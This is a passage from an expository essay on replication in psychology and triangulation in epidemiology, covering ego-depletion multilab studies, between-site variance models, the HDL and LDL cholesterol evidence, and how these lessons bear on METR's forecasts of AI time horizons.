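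Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive result. Nearly all of these results were statistically significant, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have been significant too, but only 35 were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. A smaller share of effects was significant again in social psychology (14 of 55) than in cognitive psychology (21 of 42).

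Selection can explain much of the drop. Journals mostly publish significant results, and a small study reaches significance only if it happens to find a large effect. With 20 people in each of two groups, the groups must differ by at least 0.64 standard deviations for the result to be significant. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction is more than three times the true size, even if the researchers did nothing wrong. Replication teams that report whatever they find don't have this bias, so their estimates are smaller on average.

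*A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* describes another explanation suggested by critics, that "hidden moderators" (unnoticed differences in the people or the setting) may have stopped the replications from working. The Open Science Collaboration had some evidence against this. Replications succeeded more often when the original evidence was strong (the correlation between the original p-value and replication success was −0.33, and a lower p-value means stronger evidence), while the expertise of either team made almost no difference. But a correlation across 97 studies can't rule out a hidden moderator in any one of them.

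A newer and larger programme, SCORE, got similar results. It was run by the US defence research agency DARPA and involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). As part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in psychology, economics, education and other fields. Counting each paper once, 49% of the findings were significant again in the same direction, both overall and in psychology. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For about one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect that contradicted the original.

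The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate comes from counting a replication as successful if the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval. The highest comes from pooling the original study with the replication, which lets a strong original result outweigh a failed replication.

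Even effects that replicate tend to shrink. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 14 of 26 experiments replicated, with effects about 70% of their original size, while the effects in the other 12 were close to zero. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, a 2025 programme, also required the new effect to be compatible in size with the original, and 7 of its 25 studies met this standard.

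### Ego depletion in dozens of laboratories

Ego depletion is a 1998 theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. A 2010 review of published experiments estimated a medium-sized average effect of $d = 0.62$, where $d$ is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Dozens of experiments seemed to support that result. A later review corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects and estimated an effect close to zero.

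Twenty-three laboratories ran the same ego-depletion experiment on a total of 2,141 people. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an effect size of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Commentary: Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, say that all but one of the teams had predicted a substantial effect.

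The argument then moved to the task, in which participants saw words and had to respond to the letter "e" only when certain rules allowed it. Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, objected that participants had never formed a habit of responding to every "e", so they had nothing to override. Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that people under time pressure feel the urge to respond anyway. According to Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*, the organisers chose a computerised task because they thought the original ones too elaborate for a project with many laboratories. Baumeister had recommended it, though Discover reports that he was never very keen on it. More laboratories couldn't have resolved this dispute, because they would all have used the same task.

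Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet the objection. They asked specialists in ego depletion to suggest tasks and the participating laboratories to rate them. Thirty-six laboratories then tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures. In twenty laboratories, everyone first crossed out every "e" on a page, which built the habit missing from the 2016 task. Half then got complicated new rules for a second page, and everyone tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. Less effort at tracing was supposed to indicate more depletion. In the other sixteen laboratories, people wrote a story, half of them without using the letters A and N, and then estimated things like the number of seeds in a watermelon.

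The overall effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. It was 0.12 for the procedure using the "e" task and 0.01 for the one using the writing task. People found writing without A and N far harder than ordinary writing ($d = 3.09$), while the two versions of the "e" task differed much less in difficulty ($d = 0.46$). So the procedure that demanded more extra effort produced the smaller effect, which isn't what the theory would suggest, although the tasks that followed also differed.

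*A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* used another pair of tasks in 12 laboratories and found a small but significant effect of 0.10. Together, the three projects are consistent with a small effect, but not with one near 0.62. The dozens of earlier experiments had agreed mainly because those with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

### Flexible analysis

Vohs and colleagues set rules in advance for excluding participants, such as those who made too many errors or used their phones. The rules removed 30% of the participants, more than anyone had expected. With everyone included, the effect rose from 0.06 to 0.08 and became statistically significant. Researchers who were free to choose whom to exclude after seeing the data could have reported either a failure or a success.

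In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much flexibility in collecting and analysing data can raise the rate of false positives. They simulated experiments with no real effect and tested four common choices, which were picking between two outcome measures, adding ten people per group if the first result wasn't significant, taking account of participants' sex, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. Any one of these raised the rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. They also used the same sort of flexibility with real data to produce the false finding that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

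With $k$ independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^k$, which exceeds one half once $k$ reaches 14. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance rises more slowly in practice, but a researcher can easily have far more than 14 combinations of choices.

Results can also vary when nobody is looking for a particular answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant effect.

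Part of this spread came from ambiguity in the question. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later many-analyst study, describes a reanalysis which found that the teams had interpreted the question in four ways. It also reports that results were more similar among the analyses that other experts trusted more. A precise question and good analysts would therefore have reduced the disagreement, but probably not eliminated it.

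The football study covered a single dataset, but *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), another SCORE paper, covers 100, each reanalysed by at least five independent analysts. Their choices changed the size of a result much more often than its direction. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, while 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

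Researchers can deal with this flexibility by fixing the analysis in advance or by doing a multiverse analysis, which shows every reasonable version. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of how infants learn rules, did both. Its researchers registered the choices they could justify and varied those whose effects nobody knew. Barry's reanalysis of METR's data resembles a multiverse analysis because it tries alternative curves and corrections.

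### Separating chance from differences between sites

Researchers have to run the same study at many sites to find out whether its result depends on where it took place, because fixing the analysis doesn't show this. In Many Labs 1, reported in *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), 36 groups gave the same set of short experiments to 6,344 people. Of these groups, 27 were in laboratories and 9 were online, and 11 of the 36 were outside the United States. Everyone used a web browser, so the procedure hardly varied. The experiments tested 13 effects, including anchoring, in which people's guesses about a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest move towards a number they have just seen. Ten effects replicated consistently, one replicated weakly and two did not replicate.

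The results from 36 sites will never be identical, if only because each site tests different people. A random-effects model separates this chance variation from real differences between sites. For site $i$, it assumes

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the result at site $i$, and $\mu$ is the common effect, the average true effect over all the sites that might have run the study. The site difference $u_i$ is the site's true effect minus that average. It may differ from zero because of the site's participants or staff, perhaps. The sampling error $\varepsilon_i$ comes from testing a limited number of people. The variance of $u_i$ across sites is the between-site variance, $\tau^2$. If $\tau$ is zero, every site has the same true effect.

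The number of people at a site determines roughly how large its sampling error should be. Let $s_i$ be its standard error, and let $\bar y$ be the average of the results, with more weight for the more precise ones. Then

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(y_i - \bar y)^2}{s_i^2}$$

measures how far the results scatter compared with what sampling error predicts. With $k$ sites and no real differences, $Q$ is about $k-1$ on average. A much larger value means that the sites differ by more than chance. A related figure, $I^2$, gives the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain.

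The 36 laboratories in the second ego-depletion project reported effects from −0.29 to 0.83, but sampling error explains nearly all of that spread. The average laboratory had only 68 usable participants, so sampling error alone should give the results a standard deviation of about 0.24, and the actual standard deviation was 0.25. Vohs and colleagues put $I^2$ at 2.5%, which makes $\tau$ only about 0.04. The result of 0.83 came from a laboratory with 22 participants. Only one laboratory's interval excluded zero, which is no more than chance would produce among 36, but someone who saw only that laboratory's result would have concluded that ego depletion was real.

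Many Labs 2 repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 28 findings, 125 samples and 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. About half the samples tested each finding. Fourteen findings replicated by a strict criterion, as Klein (2018) reports in slides on the project, and the median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. *Many Labs 2* (2018) found significant differences between sites ($Q$) for 11 of the 28 findings, but $\tau$ was above 0.20 for only one. Most of the 11 were among the largest effects, and just one was close to zero overall.

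These results are evidence against hidden moderators. Yarkoni (2013), in *What we can and can't learn from the Many Labs Replication Project*, gives the example of currency priming, in which seeing money supposedly makes people more favourable to capitalism. The original effect was nearly one standard deviation. If it were real but fragile, it should have appeared at some sites and not at others, but all 36 sites in Many Labs 1 had results in a narrow range around zero. Yarkoni also noticed that larger effects varied more from site to site, although many psychologists had expected small effects to vary more.

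This consistency may not generalise far. According to *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, the sites volunteered and the organisers' choice of effects was idiosyncratic. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* finds that the Many Labs 2 samples had little cultural variety and little power to detect cultural differences. The success rate also depends on which effects are chosen. Many Labs 1 replicated 10 of 13 effects, but *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes a set of replications of more doubtful findings, from the same period, in which 10 of 13 failed.

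### Why one site is never enough

With a single site, the model is $y_1 = \mu + u_1 + \varepsilon_1$. Testing more people reduces $\varepsilon_1$, and with enough of them the site measures $\mu + u_1$ almost perfectly. But its data can't separate $\mu$ from $u_1$. A result of 0.5 could come from a common effect of 0.5 at a typical site or a common effect of 0.1 at an unusual one. A single site also provides no information about $\tau^2$, the variance of $u_i$ across sites.

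If $k$ sites each test $n$ people, and a single person contributes a sampling variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

Adding people reduces the second term, but only adding sites reduces the first. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and a study has 10,000 participants in two equal groups. If the study is run at one site, its standard error is 0.20, nearly all of it from the site difference. If the same people are spread over 36 sites, it falls to 0.04. The team at the single site would report only 0.02, because it can calculate only the second term.

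Two sites are enough to estimate $\tau$, but not to estimate it well. If sampling error is negligible and the site differences follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for $\tau$ depends on the number of sites like this:

| Sites | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
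| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 36 | 0.81 | 1.3 |

Most of the gain from adding sites comes from the first few. Five independent groups would give at least a rough idea of how much results depend on who does the measuring.

### Errors in a shared protocol

Many Labs kept its procedure identical everywhere so that differences between sites would stand out. The drawback is that a fault in the procedure becomes a shared error. Adding a term $\delta$ for it gives

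$$y_i = \mu + \delta + u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

With more sites, the average gets closer to $\mu + \delta$. The problem doesn't show up in the estimate of $\tau$, which measures only how much sites differ from one another.

The 2016 argument over the "e" task was about $\delta$. The 23 laboratories had shown that the task produced little or no effect, but not whether it exhausted anyone's self-control. Successful replications have the same weakness. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share faulty measures, so that a result is "replicable, but misinterpreted".

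Psychology's finding of small differences between sites applies only to studies with a common procedure. *Kinds of Replication* cites an analysis of 68 effects from multi-laboratory projects, most of which varied little or not at all between sites. *Under my umbrella*, a paper on rating scales, points out that such projects show the low end of the variation one could observe for each effect. Varying the strength of the treatment, for instance, would usually add more. Rating scales can also hide differences, because people can't answer above the top of the scale.

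In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), Yarkoni argues that psychologists should treat the faces, words and pictures in their experiments as samples from a larger population, as they routinely do with participants. His main example is verbal overshadowing, the claim that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. In one replication, 31 laboratories showed over 2,000 people the same video of a bank robbery, and some participants described the robber before trying to identify him. Yarkoni objects that the claim is about faces in general, but the result concerns one robber in one video.

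If $m$ is the number of stimuli and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effect from one stimulus to another, the variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\omega^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

Suppose a study tests 2,000 people at 31 sites, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 between sites ($\tau$) and 0.2 between videos ($\omega$). If every site shows the same video, the standard error is 0.21, but it appears to be 0.05 if the analysis omits the variation between videos. Using twenty videos would reduce the true standard error to 0.07, while adding a thousand laboratories that show the same video would leave it at about 0.2.

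The values of $\tau$ and $\omega$ are only illustrative. Researchers cannot calculate $\omega$ from a study with one stimulus, just as they cannot calculate $\tau$ from a study at one site. Drawing stimuli at random is also hard, because there is no list of all possible robbery videos to draw from. Researchers can still use many varied stimuli, or limit their claim to the ones they used.

### How far the comparison with AI trends holds

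In these terms, METR is one site with one protocol. The AI systems it tests are like the participants, and its tasks are like the stimuli. Testing more systems reduces the random error but doesn't change METR's own $u$ and $\delta$. The closest thing to a second site is METR's second task suite, which gave a recent doubling time about a fifth shorter than the first suite did. The two suites share their makers and most of their tasks, so results from a separate group's suite could easily differ by more.

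METR's measurements are less open to Yarkoni's criticism than the experiment he discusses, which used one video to support a general claim about faces. METR uses about 80 families of tasks, and its confidence intervals allow for chance in the choice of families. But those intervals come from resampling the tasks METR wrote, so they can't account for other kinds of task. A forecast about automated AI research has to generalise beyond those tasks to work that no program can score.

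The lessons about flexible analysis also apply to forecasting. Forecasters choose the first year of the fit after seeing the results, and a later start can cut METR's doubling time by more than half. METR publishes several fits side by side, the kind of disclosure Simmons and colleagues asked for. The risk is greater when a forecaster quotes only one. A forecaster who picks the latest period because it is the steepest is selecting on the outcome, as journals do when they prefer significant results, and should expect the next period to be somewhat less steep. But there are good reasons to prefer recent data, and growth had not obviously slowed by early 2026.

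METR publishes its data, so others have been able to reanalyze it, much as in a many-analyst study. The reanalyses by ErnestScribbler and by Nguyen and Fithian largely confirmed the long-run trend, but Moss's growth curves gave very different dates. As in the SCORE reanalyses, the general conclusion was more robust than the exact number, and a forecast date depends on the exact number. All these analysts used METR's tasks and human times, so they didn't test those measurements, as a replication at a new site would.

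The comparison is weakest on the size of the effect. Many of the psychology findings that failed to replicate had only just reached significance, at about two standard errors from zero. METR's growth rate since 2023 is about nine standard errors from zero, going by its published interval. Between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon rose by a factor of about 20,000, or more than 14 doublings. Neither a journal's preference for significant results nor the choice of a convenient outcome measure could produce a rise that large if there were no real growth.

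New data shrank most effects in psychology, but they did not shrink METR's trend. Adding the systems released later in 2025 made the long-run doubling time slightly shorter. This successful replication with new systems makes it very unlikely that the trend was an accident of the systems in the first paper. The tasks were the same, however, so the replication couldn't have exposed an error in them.

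Rapid growth is therefore a much more secure finding than most of those that psychologists retested. The forecast date depends on the rate of growth, and psychology's experience is still relevant to that. If other groups measured half as many doublings over the same period, just as replications typically found effects half as large, the horizon would still have risen more than a hundredfold, but each doubling would take twice as long. A 30-month wait for a threshold would become five years. There is no particular reason to expect a reduction that large, because the filter that inflated psychology's effects hardly applies to METR. But the largest effects in Many Labs differed most between sites, so good measuring groups could agree that AI systems are improving very fast and still disagree considerably about the rate.

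If other laboratories reran METR's tasks and used METR's figures for how long the tasks take people, they would probably get similar time horizons. That agreement would mostly show that METR runs its tests competently. To estimate the between-site variance that matters for forecasts, several teams would have to write their own tasks and time their own people. Even then, they might all choose tasks that a program can score. Only a method with different biases, such as measuring how much work AI saves people in their jobs, could reveal an error caused by that shared choice.

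## How epidemiologists combine methods with different biases

In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same ego-depletion task and found little or no effect. Another hundred laboratories using that task could not have shown whether it was the right one. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, constantly face this problem. They can rarely run the ideal experiment, because they cannot, for example, randomly assign teenagers to drink for forty years, and any fault in their usual method recurs when the next team uses it.

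Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith argued in *Robust research needs many lines of evidence* (2018) that replication protects against chance findings, but that if a study's design skews its answer, faithful replications will repeat the error. They recommended triangulation, which means answering one question with several methods that have different weaknesses.

### The rules of triangulation

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as strengthening a causal conclusion by integrating results from several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Later guides quote this definition, which comes with five minimum rules. Researchers must compare at least two such approaches, and preferably more. The approaches must address the same causal question. The comparison must allow for differences in the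 timing and length of people's exposure to the supposed cause. Researchers must name the main biases of each approach. Where they can, they must also say which way each bias pushes the result, and ideally some of the biases push in opposite directions.

Write the result of method $j$ as

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta + b_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect, $b_j$ is the method's bias and $\varepsilon_j$ is random error. An ordinary meta-analysis, which averages similar studies, assumes that $b_j$ is zero. Triangulation assumes that it probably isn't, and relies on the fact that methods with unrelated biases are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer.

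Whether two biases are unrelated depends on what produces them. Confounding, where a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the disease, can affect almost any design. In a study that follows people over time, the third factor may be income or habits that nobody measured well. In a randomised trial, confounding may arise because staff subvert the random allocation. In a genetic study, it may come from ancestry, if a gene variant and the disease are both more common in one group. Because these processes differ, Lawlor and colleagues would let researchers triangulate the three designs. They don't count applying several statistical methods to one dataset as triangulation, because each method leaves the same unmeasured confounders in place. Wolters (2025) adds, in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, that a data source that misclassifies who has a disease may bias every analysis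 that uses it.

Knowing the direction of a bias makes some results much more informative than others. In many studies, children who were breastfed are slimmer later on. In Britain, better-off mothers breastfeed more, so Lawlor and colleagues expected ordinary studies to exaggerate any benefit. They compared a British cohort with cohorts from five poorer countries where better-off mothers did not breastfeed more, and found no association there. A trial of 17,046 mothers in Belarus tested a programme that greatly increased breastfeeding, but the children's body mass index was no lower at six or eleven. The programme might also have encouraged healthier habits in general, but that would have made breastfeeding look more beneficial, so it can't explain why no benefit appeared.

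Lawlor and colleagues also used a negative control, an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect. In a British cohort, breastfed children had less obesity at age seven, but their parents were also less likely to report pigeons getting into the house, and that association was just as strong. Breastfeeding can't affect whether pigeons get in, so social differences between families probably explain both associations.

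Researchers should choose their methods before they know the results. Hammerton and Munafò (2021), in *Causal inference with observational data*, warn against selecting sources afterwards because they support a conclusion. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches and running and interpreting them together.

### Cholesterol and heart attacks

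Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles, including LDL (low-density lipoprotein) and HDL (high-density lipoprotein). People with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer. Drug companies therefore hoped to prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL and raising HDL. This would work only if the cholesterol itself affected the risk, rather than accompanying something else that did.

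The original evidence was observational. Researchers measured people's cholesterol, recorded who had a heart attack, and adjusted for age, smoking and whatever else they knew about the participants. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) uses figures in which one standard deviation more HDL is associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (an odds ratio of 0.62). The main bias is confounding. People with high HDL tend to be leaner and more active, and to have less triglyceride (another fat) in their blood. Researchers measure these things imperfectly, so even after adjustment, some of the apparent benefit of HDL is probably due to better general health.

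Voight and colleagues tested this with Mendelian randomisation, a method that relies on parents passing on their genes at random. Some people inherit a variant that raises their HDL slightly. They didn't get it by exercising or earning more, and heart disease can't change it, so comparing people with and without the variant is a bit like running a trial that starts at conception. If HDL protects the heart, carriers should have fewer heart attacks, and the observational result predicts how many fewer:

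$$\text{OR}_{\text{carriers}} = \left(\text{OR}_{\text{per SD}}\right)^{\Delta}$$

About 2.6% of people carry a variant of the gene LIPG that raises HDL by 0.29 standard deviations and has no detectable effect on the other risk factors tested. If raising HDL by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 0.62, the carriers' odds ratio should be $0.62^{0.29}$, or 0.87. Voight and colleagues compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who hadn't, and found an odds ratio of 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.11. They then combined 14 common variants that affect only HDL into a genetic score, which gave an odds ratio of 0.93 per standard deviation of extra HDL, not significantly different from 1.

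The main bias in Mendelian randomisation is pleiotropy, which occurs when a gene affects the disease by a route other than the trait being studied. This happens with HDL. Voight and colleagues looked at HDL-raising variants in 15 places in the genome. Six were associated with significantly fewer heart attacks, but all six also changed LDL or triglycerides. Another variant was associated with 31% more heart attacks.

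Randomised drug trials avoid most confounding, but a drug may do more than change HDL, and trials last only a few years. *Mendelian randomisation, lipids, and cardiovascular disease* (Harrison, Holmes and Humphries, 2012) describes a trial of torcetrapib, which raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles. The organisers stopped the trial early because people on the drug had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Torcetrapib may have harmed them by affecting their blood pressure, so this trial alone couldn't show whether raising HDL helps. According to *CANHEART*, several large trials of other CETP blockers and of niacin also failed to improve outcomes. In 2017, a trial of another CETP blocker, anacetrapib, found about 9% fewer major coronary events, but the drug also lowered LDL, which could account for the benefit.

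For LDL, all three kinds of evidence pointed to a causal effect:

| | Observational odds ratio (95% interval) | Genetic odds ratio (95% interval) | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more HDL | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) | Raising HDL gave no clear benefit of its own |
| One standard deviation more LDL | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) | Lowering LDL prevented heart attacks |

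Confounding is the simplest explanation of the HDL results, because it would make HDL look protective in observational studies, and those are the studies that found strong protection. The genetic method is unlikely to have been too weak to detect an effect. Voight and colleagues also tested LDL as a positive control, a test on an effect already known to exist, and nine of ten variants that raise LDL significantly raised the risk of a heart attack.

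A gene variant that lowers HDL gave a similar result. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes Danish research on people with one faulty copy of the gene ABCA1, who have much lower HDL all their lives. In one Danish cohort, HDL lower by that amount was associated with a 70% higher rate of heart disease. But the carriers' odds ratio for heart disease was 0.93, with a wide confidence interval (0.53 to 1.62).

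Judging whether two methods agree requires knowing how their estimates should differ. On the logarithmic scale, the genetic and observational estimates are about two and a half standard errors apart for both HDL and LDL. Voight and colleagues still call the LDL results concordant. They are right, because both estimates show harm, and the genetic one should be larger if cholesterol damages arteries gradually over a lifetime. By the same reasoning, a protective effect of HDL should have looked larger in the genetic data than in the observational data, but it looked smaller.

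The length of exposure also explains why trials find a smaller effect of LDL than genetic studies do. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, put the effect in trials at roughly 40% of the effect in genetic studies for the same difference in LDL. They consider this ratio stable enough to convert one estimate into the other, at least in principle.

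The agreement on LDL would be weaker evidence if the drug trials and the genetic studies shared a bias. Statins lower LDL by blocking an enzyme, and variants of the gene HMGCR affect the same enzyme. If blocking it also protects the heart in some way unrelated to LDL, both methods would overstate the benefit of lowering LDL. Lawlor and colleagues therefore advise against triangulating statin trials with HMGCR variants. Only one of the ten LDL variants that Voight and colleagues tested individually is at HMGCR, so their result hardly depends on it.

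The case against HDL is not quite conclusive. The genetic interval extends down to 0.68, so it excludes the strong protection seen in observational studies but not a moderate effect. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* calls the genetic findings inconsistent and points out that variants that reduce CETP activity raise HDL and lower the risk of heart disease. Harrison and colleagues had already replied that such variants also affect LDL. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* raises a better objection in its review of genetic studies of the particles themselves. Cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles seems to go with lower risk, and larger particles with higher risk. If that is right, total HDL cholesterol was the wrong thing to measure, and adding more methods that relied on it would not have identified the protective part.

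### Bracketing

If one method overestimates an effect and another underestimates it, the true value should lie between them. In the notation above, if $b_{\text{over}} \ge 0$ and $b_{\text{under}} \le 0$, then on average

$$\hat\theta_{\text{under}} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \hat\theta_{\text{over}}$$

Gutierrez and colleagues describe this as finding upper and lower bounds. To allow for random error, researchers can take the lower confidence limit of the underestimate and the upper confidence limit of the overestimate. The true value could be anywhere between these limits, and the midpoint isn't especially likely to be right, because the two biases may not be equally large.

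Lawlor and colleagues describe how a single study can supply both bounds. Researchers ask people with bowel cancer about a suspected cause, such as something in their diet, and put the same questions to two control groups, healthy people and patients with other cancers. Patients may over-report anything they think caused their illness, so the comparison with healthy people may exaggerate the effect. Comparing them with other cancer patients roughly cancels this bias, because both groups have a similar reason to over-report. But if the suspected cause also contributes to those other cancers, it will be common among these controls too, and the effect on bowel cancer will look too small.

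Suppose, for illustration, that the true odds ratio is 1.5 and over-reporting inflates the comparison with healthy people by a third, to 2.0. If the exposure also raises the odds of the other cancers by a factor of 1.2, the comparison with other patients gives 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. The true value lies between the two estimates.

Suppose the researchers have misjudged the direction of one bias, and the exposure slightly protects against the other cancers, with an odds ratio of 0.8. The comparison with other patients then gives 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. Researchers who still believe that this comparison underestimates the effect will conclude that the true odds ratio is between 1.9 and 2.0. This bracket misses the true value of 1.5, but it looks like better evidence because it is much narrower than the correct one.

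Sometimes researchers can tell that something is wrong because the method that should give the higher estimate gives the lower one. When Lawlor and colleagues compared estimates of how much lower systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) reduces heart disease, they expected observational studies to exaggerate the benefit, because people with lower pressure also tend to be thinner. They expected drug trials to exaggerate it too, because the drugs also lower diastolic pressure, the other number. They thought the genetic estimate was probably about right, so it should have been the smallest. It was the largest, and the trials gave the smallest.

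The likely reason is again the length of exposure. People in the trials had lower blood pressure for 4.6 years on average, those in the observational studies for 13.2 years, and those with the genetic variants for their whole lives, or about 55 years. When researchers plotted the benefit against the length of exposure, the three results were broadly consistent. Someone who used the trial estimate as an upper limit on the benefit of lifelong lower blood pressure would have set the limit too low, even if they had judged the direction of the trials' bias correctly, because they would have broken the rule that all the methods must address the same question. Length of exposure is a plausible explanation, but it fits only three points, so it still needs a separate test.

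Bracketing also fails if every method errs in the same direction, because the true value then lies outside the range of estimates. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that different designs may share a bias without anyone noticing. Adding another method helps only if there is reason to think it errs in the opposite direction.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had worked on a similar problem decades earlier. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a test for whether a questionnaire or rating measures the trait it is supposed to measure. They proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose researchers measure people's sociability and anxiety, once by questionnaire and once by asking their friends. The correlations might look like either of these invented columns:

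| Pair of measurements | Measures work | Measures mostly reflect the method |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait, so the values in the top row should be high. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't agree too much, so the values in the other rows should be lower. In the right-hand column, a person's answers about sociability and anxiety resemble each other more than either resembles what friends report. The questionnaire seems to pick up a general habit of answering, such as agreeing with every statement. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would see two scores that agree and might take that as support for both.

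The requirement for discriminant validity is easy to forget because agreement seems like enough. Epidemiologists' controls serve much the same purpose. The genetic method found an effect for LDL but none for HDL, so it doesn't give the same answer for everything. The observational method failed to discriminate when it appeared to show that breastfeeding deters pigeons.

The biologist Richard Levins applied a similar idea to theory in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Any ecosystem model that is simple enough to solve must make some false assumptions. Levins suggested building several models with different false assumptions and trusting the conclusions that follow from all of them. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. Agreement among models gives weaker support than agreement among measurements, since models can agree without anyone having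 checked them against nature.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments, instruments and measurements. He called a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways. He also warned that robustness can be an illusion. Many mathematical models had predicted that natural selection between groups of organisms should be weak, but the biologist Michael Wade showed that they shared simplifying assumptions that biased them toward that result, so the models weren't independent.

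### When methods disagree

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga accepts that agreement between independent methods is good evidence, but argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that scientists seldom get it. Different methods often give contradictory results, or results so unlike one another that it is unclear whether they conflict. His example is the question of whether influenza spreads mainly through the air or by contact. Looking for agreement doesn't help when methods disagree. Scientists then need to weigh the methods against each other, and they have no agreed way to do that.

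Combining methods is difficult when their results conflict. In research on alcohol and dementia, a reader could find support for either defending or condemning a daily glass of wine. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 73,330 people in which those who drank little or nothing had the lowest risk of dementia. A Swedish twin study found no significant difference in risk between light or moderate drinkers and abstainers, while a Finnish twin study found the lowest risk among light drinkers. One genetic study linked higher alcohol consumption to more Alzheimer's disease. Another found no effect on whether people developed the disease, but an earlier onset among those who did.

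People who use triangulation acknowledge much of this. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lists the lack of standardisation as a weakness, since experts can choose what to emphasise and what to downplay. *The GALENOS approach to triangulating evidence*, by Tonia, Higgins and colleagues, also says that no standard method exists, and offers a structured one for combining studies of humans and animals.

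One reply to Stegenga is that disagreement between methods can be useful if researchers know how each method tends to go wrong. Lawlor and colleagues tried to estimate how a pregnant woman's blood sugar affects her baby's weight. Observational studies suggested about 115 grams more for each extra millimole per litre of glucose, while a genetic study and a trial both suggested more than 300 grams. A simple majority would favour the higher figure, but the trial hadn't monitored glucose in the untreated women. Lawlor and colleagues had to assume it stayed at its starting level, although glucose normally rises late in pregnancy. They had expected this assumption to inflate the trial's estimate, which did look too high when they plotted the results against weeks of exposure.

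This is a better analysis than a vote, but it didn't produce an answer. Lawlor and colleagues concluded that they needed more evidence, specifically sibling comparisons and studies that monitor glucose repeatedly in populations with different confounders. Stegenga's objection therefore still applies to anyone who has to decide now.

Unbiased studies can also disagree because a treatment works better in one country than in another. Wolters calls distinguishing such real differences from bias arguably the biggest challenge in triangulation, and suggests applying several methods to the same dataset to find the most likely biases. This keeps the population fixed while the method changes, but it can't reveal faults in the data.

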